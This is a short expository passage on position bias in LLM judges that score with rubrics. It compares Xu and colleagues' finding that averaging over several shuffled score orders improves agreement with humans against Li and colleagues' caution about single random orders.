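Listing a rubric's scores in several different orders and averaging the results cancels much of the position bias within the rubric. In Xu and colleagues' study, averaging over ten orders improved correlation with human scores in 8 of 12 combinations of judge and dataset, by up to 0.083. The gains came mostly from strongly biased judges. Random orders worked about as well as carefully balanced ones, and three orders gave 70% of the gain from ten. Scoring a text ten times in the same order gave only 8% of that gain, so most of the benefit came from varying the order.

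Changes to the prompt were less effective. Telling judges to ignore the order of the options had almost no effect, and writing the rubric as prose made the bias about a fifth stronger. Adding worked examples for both ends of the scale reduced the bias by about a third.

Li and colleagues, by contrast, advised against random orders because they often lowered a judge's agreement with the reference scores. The two findings are compatible because Li and colleagues scored each answer once with a shuffled rubric, while Xu and colleagues averaged over several shuffled rubrics. With only one, the judge has to read a jumbled scale, and its preference for certain positions isn't averaged out. An evaluator who can make only one call per answer is probably better off with an orderly scale, but one who can make three should vary the order.
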